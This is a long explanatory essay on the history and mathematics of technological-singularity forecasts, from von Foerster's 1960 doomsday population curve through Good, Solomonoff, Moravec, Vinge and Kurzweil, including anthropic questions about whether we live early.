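# Forecasts of a technological singularity, and whether we live early in the history of intelligence

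## What is being dated, and what it would mean to be early

The technological singularity is a forecast event in which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast for humans to follow. Since 1960, people have predicted dates for it, or for something close to it, by extrapolating trends in population, computer speed, economic output and, recently, the measured abilities of AI systems. Physicists have asked how much computation the laws of physics allow. Philosophers and astronomers have asked whether it is credible that we live just before such an event, or near the beginning of the history of intelligence.

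One of the oldest dates in this literature has just passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of self-accelerating AI research, noted that the population was still finite. It had begun to fall behind the curve around 1993 as birth rates dropped, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026).

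That calculation was about population growth, not machines. The three researchers had dated a mathematical singularity, the point in time at which a quantity in a growth model reaches infinity. No real population can become infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world by then, and it may stop decades sooner, as this one did.

### Events that share the name

The word was already in use for technology by 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress and an approaching "essential singularity in the history of the race". Writers have since used the term in many ways. Sandberg counted nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Several of them appear in the 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge that made the term popular.

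Dated forecasts mostly concern five events. Human-level AI is a machine that does intellectual work about as well as a person. Superintelligence is a machine that does it far better than any person. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI systems and capability rises rapidly. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that this would happen once machines could design better machines. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. The fourth event is a horizon past which prediction fails, which Vinge described as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This horizon depends on the forecasters as well as the machines, since better models would push it back. The fifth is a mathematical infinity, the point where an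 equation for progress goes to infinity. Sandberg found few people, if any, who think that progress itself will become infinite.

Any of these can happen without the others. Superintelligence could arrive after decades of steady work, without an intelligence explosion. An explosion could begin while machines were still worse than people at most things, provided they were good enough at AI research. Social change could become too fast to predict even without superintelligence.

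So two people can name different years for the singularity and expect the same future. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long put human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Kahn (2026) explains in *Welcome to the singularity* that Kurzweil uses the word for a time when AI exceeds the collective intelligence of humanity and people merge with their computers. Someone who shared all of Kurzweil's expectations but used "singularity" for human-level AI would say 2029.

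Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has dated two of these events. On 17 October 2026 he told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok that the singularity had begun that year. In the text of the speech, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, uses the word to mean that AI drives science and technology forward so fast that people struggle to keep up. A month earlier he had put his name to the paper by Chan and colleagues, which states that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. The two claims are compatible because they concern different events. They are also compatible with the forecast of the AI Futures Project, whose November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), dates the intelligence explosion to 2027 in its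 title. Clark's evidence that the singularity has begun is a set of striking cases, including AI-generated solutions to old mathematical problems and viruses that researchers designed with AI. He calls them first signs, and they don't yet establish that science as a whole has sped up.

Agreement on a year can mislead in the same way. In August 2026 Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. That matches Clark's year, but their evidence is different. Kahn reports that incorporations through Stripe's service for new companies more than doubled, and that new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50 per cent in a year. Cheap AI tools that let one person run a firm could produce those figures even if no machine approached human ability across the full range of tasks and science did not speed up. The Collisons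 conceded that the term "singularity" was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

### Three growth curves

Behind most of the dates stands a growth curve. Let A be whatever is growing: population, economic output, the capability of AI systems. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that covers a whole family of curves (he writes r for the exponent p):

dA/dt = k A^p

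The left side is the speed at which A grows, k is a constant, and p measures how strongly that speed depends on A's current size. If p = 0, the speed is constant and A follows a straight line. If p is between 0 and 1, A eventually rises above any straight line but falls below any growing exponential.

At p = 1 the speed is proportional to A. Divide both sides by A, integrate, and write A₀ for the starting value:

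A(t) = A₀ e^(kt)

This is exponential growth. The doubling time is ln 2 / k at every level of A, and A remains finite at every date.

At p = 2 the speed is proportional to the square of A. Dividing by A² and integrating gives 1/A = 1/A₀ − kt, and so:

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀), where A becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, which von Foerster and his colleagues found in the population record. Its doubling time is 1/(2kA), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With A₀ = 1 and k = 0.01 per year, the first three doublings take 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and the infinite series of doublings takes exactly 100 years in total.

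Logistic growth needs one more term, a brake that takes hold as A approaches a ceiling K:

dA/dt = cA(1 − A/K)

While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. Later, growth slows and the curve levels off at K, forming an S. In the table, all three curves start at 1 and grow at first by 1 per cent a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
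|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4.00 | 2.04 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10.00 | 2.32 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100.00 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.52 |
| 200 | 7.39 | – | 5.06 |
| 400 | 54.60 | – | 9.04 |

After ten years the three values are within 1 per cent of one another, and few real measurements could tell them apart. But A reaches 10 in year 90 on the hyperbola and in year 230 on the exponential, and never reaches it on the logistic curve, which only approaches its ceiling.

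An exponential curve doesn't single out a date, so anyone who extrapolates one has to take a threshold from somewhere else, such as an estimate of the computing power of a human brain, and find the year in which the curve crosses it. The forecast can be wrong because of the threshold even if the curve holds. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a specific date, but that date is very sensitive to the exponent p. For any p above 1, it is t = 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)). Lowering p from 2 to 1.39 in the example moves the date from year 100 to year 256, and at p = 1 there is no such date. Growth can even outrun every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, whose solution is an exponential of an exponential.

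The exponent may also change over time. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* reports the economist Javier Birchenall's view that von Foerster's mathematics was sound, but that he mistook a temporary demographic pattern for a timeless law. Ord argues more generally for keeping such models. He isn't sure that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite, but a hyperbola that holds only for a short time may still describe a very large rise in capability better than an exponential does. Sandberg lists authors, including the physicist Theodore Modis, who use "singularity" to mean the inflexion point of the logistic curve, where growth is fastest and begins to slow. In the table, that point falls near year 198.

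Li and colleagues calculate how soon an observer could tell steady exponential progress from accelerating progress, in a model where AI capability advances by separate improvements that arrive at random times. Their observer knows the starting rate of improvements and the factor by which each one would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. To keep her chance of error at 5 per cent, she needs about 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3) improvements, where ℓ is the logarithm of that factor. With p = 1.39, the paper's illustrative value, and improvements of 1 per cent each, she needs about 130 improvements, and about 60 per cent of the expected wait until capability becomes infinite still remains. If each improvement doubles capability, she needs only about eight, but they take up about nine tenths of the wait. Real observers know neither the starting rate nor the factor, and they see papers and model releases,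 which are an imperfect record of the underlying improvements.

### Three senses of "early"

Calling our own time early also requires saying what it is early in. A person is early among all humans who will ever live if most of them will be born after her. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far. If another 100 billion follow, someone born today is in the middle of the birth order; if 100 trillion follow, she is in about the first 0.1%. Humanity is early among civilisations if most of the technological civilisations that will ever exist have yet to appear, regardless of how many humans there are. And people live at an unusually influential time if they can do more than people at other times to shape what comes afterwards, wherever they fall in the birth order.

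People can be early in one of these senses and late in another. If humanity died out in 2100, people alive now would turn out to have been late among humans. They might still have belonged to one of the first civilisations in the universe, and if they could have prevented the disaster, they would have lived at a more influential time than anyone before them. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, proposes something similar. He assumes that the history leading to industrial society included six hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions so improbable that the expected wait for each exceeds the habitable life of a planet. He then argues that the Industrial Revolution, which he dates from about 1700, began a terminal phase of human existence. Six hard steps would make civilisations rare, so ours could well be the first in a large region of space, and a terminal phase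 would put people alive now near the end of human history.

If trillions of people or machine minds live after a singularity, everyone alive today is among the very earliest observers, and someone who reasons as if she were a random member of the whole group should find her position surprising. How far that counts against a vast future depends on whether she imagines a draw from the observers who actually exist (the self-sampling assumption) or from all who might have existed (the self-indication assumption). A singularity elsewhere, long ago, could have left engineering that we would see across the sky. Astronomers have found none, so either few civilisations came before ours or their histories did not end in that kind of expansion, and the second possibility is a reason to doubt forecasts that ours will. A forecast that puts the singularity ten or twenty years away also puts its readers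 among the few generations, out of thousands, who could influence it. Someone who thinks that improbable from the outset will want stronger evidence for a near date than for a remote one.

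## Before 1980: the first dates, from coal, population and machine design

The American historian Henry Adams predicted a date for runaway technological progress about half a century before Ulam used the word "singularity" in print. In 1904 he generalised the doubling rate of coal output into a "Law of Acceleration" for all technology. According to Fisher and Severini (2025) in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of long-range predictions about technology, he later extended the law to "Thought", which he believed advanced as regularly as a body under the laws of motion. By 1909 he had concluded that progress would come to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

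A quantity that doubles at a steady rate grows exponentially, so it never becomes infinite at a finite date. To get a date, Adams had to assume that change would accelerate faster than exponentially, which the coal figures did not show. He also had to apply a law based on coal, which people could weigh, to thought, for which nobody had a comparable series of measurements. No measured quantity had become infinite by the end of 2025.

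Ulam's 1958 report of a remark by von Neumann, written the year after von Neumann died, describes a similar future but gives no date. Von Neumann said that the "ever-accelerating progress of technology" seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity", "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The remark includes no growth curve and no cause for the acceleration, and it survives only in Ulam's recollection. Von Neumann may not have meant infinite growth. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function varies so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. If he meant the term technically, he was describing a limit on prediction, which is closer to Vinge's horizon than to Adams's vertical line.

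### The population curve of 1960

Von Foerster and his two colleagues had data. They also had a reason to expect faster than exponential growth, though not one about machines.

Biologists' population models usually include a limit on growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they crowd one another, and then their numbers level off along a logistic curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people are different because they communicate. Animals that communicate poorly compete with one another for food and space, whereas people form coalitions, and a population with enough coalitions behaves like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population can then protect its members better and improve their living conditions, so growth speeds up as numbers rise.

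To turn this into an equation, they let a, the yearly growth per person, depend on the population N:

a = a₀ N^(1/k)

The population as a whole grows by a times N each year, so:

dN/dt = a₀ N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the general growth equation with the exponent p = 1 + 1/k, and its solution is:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

Here t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite, and K is a constant that depends on a₀ and k.

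The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and threw out those that seemed to have copied one another. They then used the method of least squares to find the values of t₀, K and k that brought the curve closest to the data:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical gap between curve and data was about 7 per cent. They gave k as 0.990, plus or minus 0.009, which makes p about 2.01, almost exactly the value of 2 that gives a hyperbola. They had proposed only a "weak" dependence of growth on population, but the fitted dependence was strong, with the growth rate doubling when the population doubled.

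The date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so it could have fallen anywhere between 2021 and 2032. The calculated date of 2026.87, rounded to two decimals, fits any day from 12 to 16 November, and Friday the 13th, von Foerster's birthday, was chosen for effect. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Even if the date of infinite population is moved to the end of the range, with the other constants unchanged, the formula gives about 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the real number.

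As evidence that the date was stable, the paper estimated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday using the same formula and the population figures of their day: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It put its own margin of error at about ten years. Most of that improvement comes from being closer to the date. As a share of the time remaining, the error falls only from about a quarter for Charlemagne to about a seventh for Napoleon, and hardly changes after that.

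They also extended the curve backwards. It reaches a single person, "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers then thought the universe was only about 24 billion years old. They attributed this discrepancy to their assumption about communication, which loses its meaning in the remote past. They considered less carefully whether communication might stop driving growth in the near future.

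The form of the equation guaranteed that N would become infinite at a finite date for any positive value of k. The data could move that date, and a very large k would have put it in the remote future, but no value of k could have produced a population that levels off. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse makes this criticism in an article summarised in Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026), arguing that the way a model is built limits the results it can give. He also says that von Foerster designed the equation to reach the result he wanted. That claim is harder to reconcile with the close fit, since the data could have favoured a curve much nearer to an exponential.

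### Thirty good years, then failure

For about three decades the formula predicted the population well, and if anything its results were too low. The table compares them with rounded figures for the actual population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | just over 4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | above 5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |
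| start of 2026 | 205 | about 8.3 |

In a letter to *Science* in 1987, Stuart Umpleby pointed out that the world had 4.414 billion people in 1980, more than the 3.969 billion the formula predicted. EIKE's *Es ist soweit! Laut Science Magazine* (2026), from a German climate-sceptic group, quotes both figures, and the second is easy to confirm from the formula. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the equation predicted population better than most experts did for decades, and textbooks of genetics, ecology and demography cited it, usually uncritically.

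By then, the slowdown in population growth that made the formula fail had already begun. EIKE reports that world population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, three years after the paper appeared, and had fallen to about 0.9 per cent by 2023. In the formula, the growth rate always rises, because it equals 0.99 divided by the number of years left. This gives a rate of about 1.6 per cent for 1963 and about 26 per cent for 2023.

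These rates also explain why the failure took so long to show. In the early 1960s the real population was growing faster than the curve, and it built up a lead. Based on the milestones in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the population was about 7 per cent above the curve in 1960, 13 per cent above it on reaching four billion in 1974, and 6 per cent above it on reaching five billion in 1987. The lead was gone around 1993. Someone who looked only at the number of people would therefore have had good reason to trust the formula for thirty years, though the growth rate could have shown the problem much earlier.

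The essayist Scott Alexander dates the curve's failure to right after the paper's publication, writing in *1960* (2019) that the population left its hyperbolic path in 1961. He is roughly right about the acceleration, which stopped in the early 1960s, but the population itself stayed above the fitted curve for another three decades.

Population had boomed mainly because fewer people died young, the demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science. Better sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease had kept more children alive. Growth slowed because death rates can fall only so far, and because parents tend to have fewer children once most of them survive. Spears says specialists already knew this when von Foerster was writing. But in Cohen's view, von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", and nobody in 1960 could have known that the peak in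 growth was so close.

Alexander describes the same break as a feedback loop that broke. For most of history, he argues, better technology produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people made more inventions. The mechanism in the 1960 paper was cooperation, so Alexander's account is closer to the economist Michael Kremer's later model of population and technology. Both mechanisms depend on extra output leading to a larger population. That link failed in the twentieth century, as couples began to have fewer children than they could have fed. Output kept growing, but more of the gain went into higher incomes rather than larger families.

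Population would have fallen below the curve even if parents had wanted as many children as possible. The curve's doubling time is about half the number of years left: 34 years in 1960, five and a half in 2016, and six months in late 2025, which is faster than human beings can reproduce. (The paper gives a factor of 0.445, but its equation yields 0.503. The slightly shorter doubling times in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) match the smaller factor.) Alexander puts the biological limit at one doubling per generation. With generations of 25 years, the formula exceeded that limit in about 1977. The limit is crude, since a population with very large families and few deaths could grow faster, but the formula would exceed a higher limit only a few years later.

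### Objections, replies and the day itself

The first critics, mathematicians and demographers, wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", SciTechDaily reports, and its three authors defended both their mathematics and their conclusion. In March 1961 the journal printed *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), an exchange between six correspondents and the three authors.

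It is still unclear how seriously von Foerster meant any of it. He had trained as a magician in Austria, and he never wrote about human population again. The historian Alan MacEachern went through his papers for the essay *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* and found that von Foerster and his coauthors had first planned to have humanity "choke" to death before they settled on "squeezed". He also found that *Science* had sent von Foerster a letter it meant to publish, and that von Foerster took it for an attack and wrote a withering reply. When he learned at the last moment that the letter was a joke, he hurriedly rewrote his reply.

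The paper also had a practical purpose. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a means of holding the population steady much as a thermostat holds a temperature. Since nobody wished to shorten lives, this meant cutting the birth rate to about half, or an average family of just over two children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to SciTechDaily, though mostly not for the paper's reasons. In *Doomsday Friday* (2026), the policy scholar Roger Pielke attributes the fall to rising incomes, more schooling and urbanisation, and says that families chose to have fewer children. Some governments used force, with sterilisations in India in the 1970s and the one-child policy in China, but Spears thinks that birth rates would probably have fallen there anyway.

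Pielke also defends the forecast, up to a point. The paper said that population would approach infinity if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. On this reading, the paper is a proof that the trend had to end, and it did end. The text only partly supports that reading. The paper also claimed that doomsday could be predicted to within about ten years, and it was confident that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations. A reader in 1960 could fairly have taken the date as a forecast.

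The forecast was of little use for making decisions under either reading. Pielke compares it with weather forecasting, where forecasters make predictions every day and soon learn how often they were wrong. Nobody had a record of 66-year population forecasts to judge this one against. Its close fit to past data did not make up for this, because the past contained no example of the change that was about to happen.

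A report published in October 2026 listed 17 major catastrophic threats, two of which, nuclear war and harmful uses of AI, might lead to human extinction. Woolhouse argued the next month that if such warnings deserve more trust than von Foerster's, the people who issue them should explain what makes them different. This is a fair demand, and to meet it, a forecaster who relies on a fitted curve has to explain why the growth will continue and what observers would see if that reason failed.

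### Good's argument from machine design

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion used no historical data at all. It starts from a definition and runs in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
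4. Those machines could design still better ones, so an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the date was a separate judgement about how fast computing would advance. The four steps describe what would follow if someone built the machine, so the missed date does not refute them.

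The first three steps are hard to dispute. If a machine beats people at every intellectual task, and design is such a task, then it beats them at design. Someone may still deny that such a machine is possible or that people will ever build it. The fourth step is weaker. A machine that designs better than people can improve on their designs, but it doesn't follow that it can keep making large improvements to its own. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, and successive redesigns add 50 points, 25, 12.5 and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, as Good says, but none reaches 200.

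Good's argument has a second gap, because it doesn't specify how quickly the redesigns follow one another. If every redesign raises ability by half and takes a year, ability grows exponentially, with no mathematical singularity. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many redesigns fit into two years. Good's premises are compatible with all three cases. Researchers later wrote equations for this kind of research feedback to distinguish the cases. Li and colleagues named the random growth process in their model a "Good process" after him.

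Even with these gaps, Good's argument identifies a cause that people can look for before its effects appear in the totals, which a fitted curve cannot do. Von Foerster and his colleagues also had a cause in mind, but their fit tested only the shape of the curve, which would have been the same whether cooperation or technology was driving growth. Their 24 data points were population totals and did not record how many children people wanted, which turned out to be decisive. Good's argument depends on whether machines can design better machines, and observers can examine that directly. The argument doesn't give a date, so anyone who wants one has to estimate separately when machines will reach the required ability and how quickly each round of design will follow the last.

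Alexander combines the two lines of thought in his essay. He argues that industrial machines multiplied the work one person could do, but "tractors can't invent things", so adding machines did not add inventors as adding people once had. AI systems that could do research would restore the link between growth and the number of inventors. Money would buy machines, the machines would make discoveries, and the discoveries would produce more money. Falling human fertility could not break this loop, but it would weaken if each discovery made the next one harder to find by more than the added machines could offset.

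## 1983 to 2005: dates from the speed of computers

Good gave a cause but no date. From the 1980s, forecasters based their dates on computer hardware, which had long been improving steadily. They estimated how many operations a second a human brain performs, then extrapolated the falling price of computation to predict the year in which a machine as powerful as a brain would become affordable.

Suppose that a fixed budget buys C operations a second today, that matching a brain takes B, and that the price of computation halves every h years. Then:

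wait = h × log₂(B / C)

The predicted date depends on the logarithm of the computation a brain needs, so even large errors in that estimate have a relatively small effect. If a brain needs ten times as much computation as the forecaster thought, the date moves by only 3.3 halvings of the price. An error of 1,000 times moves it by ten halvings, which take 20 years if prices halve every two years and 40 if they halve every four. But the formula only predicts when the hardware will be affordable, and machine intelligence arrives that year only if somebody has worked out the software by then.

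### Solomonoff: machines that join the research

Ray Solomonoff, a physicist who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, asked what would happen once machines could do computer science. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) set out seven milestones, the first of which had already passed.

| Milestone | What it is | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting on AI | 1956 |
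| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more probably 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine close to human ability at solving problems in several fields | A few years after C and D |
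| F | Machines with the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | Machines with many times that capacity | About 11 years after the hardware becomes cheap enough |

He thought milestone B was the bottleneck because too few people worked on general theory, and the commercial success of expert systems, programs built on many facts about one field, was drawing graduate students away from it. Language models can now read English text. They acquired this skill by learning, which he considered essential, but without the general theory he expected to come first.

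For the last step he wrote two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, starting at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. R is yearly spending on AI computers, in units where R = 1 would buy, in one year at starting prices, as much capacity as the entire human community has. Then:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

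The first equation describes how spending on machines enlarges the community, and the second describes how a larger community makes computer prices fall faster. Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that human researchers alone halve the price every four years. When there are as many machines as human researchers, c is 2 and the price halves every two years.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time, and integrating gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this back into the first equation leaves:

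dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, the square dominates and growth has the exponent p = 2, as in von Foerster's population curve, so the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive spending. Solomonoff gives the wait as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Solving the equation exactly gives slightly shorter waits of 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years. Cutting spending to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because human researchers keep lowering the price in the meantime.

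To estimate dates, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to equal the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving would reduce that to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity in about 2036. If the general theory took the full 50 years, his other intervals would put milestone G at about 2070.

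Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, writing that such results usually mean the equations have broken down. He expected growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He also acknowledged that computation had kept getting cheaper only because new technologies had replaced old ones, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and that only faith based on past performance supported expecting the same from technologies not yet discovered. His second equation contains a stronger assumption, that each halving of the price takes the same amount of research as the one before. In an afterthought, he allowed that brain-equivalent hardware might cost three to ten times his estimate, which would delay the date by up to 13 years. He thought another error might cancel this one, because the parts of one large machine would cooperate better than separate scientists do, so fewer machines would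 be needed.

A simpler version of the argument became better known. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the idea, credits Solomonoff with the argument and quotes a short form of it that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk, published in 1996. Computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work. When machines as able as people take over that work, the first doubling takes two years. The machines now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then half a year, and so on:

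2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The total depends on the ratio between successive terms. If each doubling takes 1.8 times as much work as the last, the ratio is 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the sum is 20 years. If each takes twice as much work, the extra speed only offsets the extra difficulty, so every doubling takes two years and speed grows exponentially without ever becoming infinite. The series also holds only if every part of the cycle, including building chip factories, speeds up with the machines. Ord has since analysed how much depends on the generation time, which is the length of each cycle.

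The economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected on a mailing list that computer power is not the same as smartness. Yudkowsky (1998) later said he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback and that it did not describe a plausible situation. Among other faults, it assumed that the doubling time would continue indefinitely and left out gains in intelligence, as opposed to speed. His 1996 article put the singularity in 2021. Chalmers notes that by 2010 Yudkowsky had marked the article as obsolete and no longer endorsed the date or the argument from hardware trends.

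### Moravec: from the retina to the brain

All of these dates depended on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, produced the most influential one. As a student in the early 1970s, he found that his computer was far too slow to process a robot's stereo vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* how his forecasts changed over the next 25 years.

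| Made in | Brain, operations per second | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | After about ten years of Apollo-scale effort |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, while the computer expected to match it changed from a national project to a household purchase. Moravec changed the machine because nobody would pay for the bigger ones. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) asks why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to produce one imitation human when millions of real ones were available.

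He based the later figures on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and programmers had written software for the same job. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in the image, about ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions a second. In the usual unit, this is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
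4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so it needs 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the last step, scaling up from the retina to the brain by volume. The chapter gives the retina about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, or 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count instead would give the brain a trillion instructions a second, a hundredth of the published figure. Moravec had used neuron counts in 1988 and switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The size difference is a reason to choose a higher estimate than neuron count gives, but it doesn't show that computation rises in proportion to volume.

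The estimate also assumes very good software. A hundred trillion instructions per second is 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire a thousand precisely timed pulses a second. He was counting on efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Vision programs did this for the retina, but nobody knew how to write such programs for the rest of the brain.

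In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have brain-level hardware in the 2020s. He checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess, where IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to a problem as strange as chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

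Other writers took up the method. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared several estimates of the brain's processing power with the trend in hardware, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

### Vinge's window

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes the passage, in which he compares the arrival of greater intelligences to the centre of a black hole and says only that it will happen "soon". He was thinking partly of his own trade, and wrote that a novelist who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

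Ten years later he gave dates. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described four routes to intelligence beyond the human level:

- computers that are themselves superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

The science writer Charles Platt had pointed out that, for thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising results within the next thirty. Vinge therefore named calendar years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The version he presented at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, opens with the claim that the technological means would exist within thirty years (by 2023).

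Vinge was confident partly because there were four routes, but he says three of them depend on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would delay all three. He predicted that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design of better hardware. The clock speeds of ordinary processors did largely level off in the middle of that decade, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip and total computing power kept growing.

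In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) kept the same window and judged that hardware was still following Moravec's projection. He now expected little from biology, and listed networks of tiny sensors and processors embedded in everyday objects as a separate route. He died in 2024. His window for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any of these routes closes at the end of 2030.

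### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the hardware argument famous. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by a research group that studies AI forecasts, collects the numbers from across the book. With the multiplication filled in, they run:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations a second. For roughly ten billion people, that is 10¹⁶ each, a hundred times Moravec's figure.
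2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations a second.
3. The world will by then spend at least $10¹² a year on computation, or a billion times $1,000.
4. Each year's new hardware will therefore perform at least 10¹⁷ × 10⁹ = 10²⁶ computations a second, as much as all human brains.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations a second. At the same spending, a year's new hardware will perform 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.

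Kurzweil puts the singularity at the fifth step because he thinks the fourth does not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the threshold should be a billion times human intelligence, or why machines equal to all of humanity would not already be disruptive. If equality were enough, Kurzweil's figures would put the singularity in the early 2030s. AI Impacts also notes that he compares all human brains with one year's production of hardware, when he should compare them with all the machines in use. This makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

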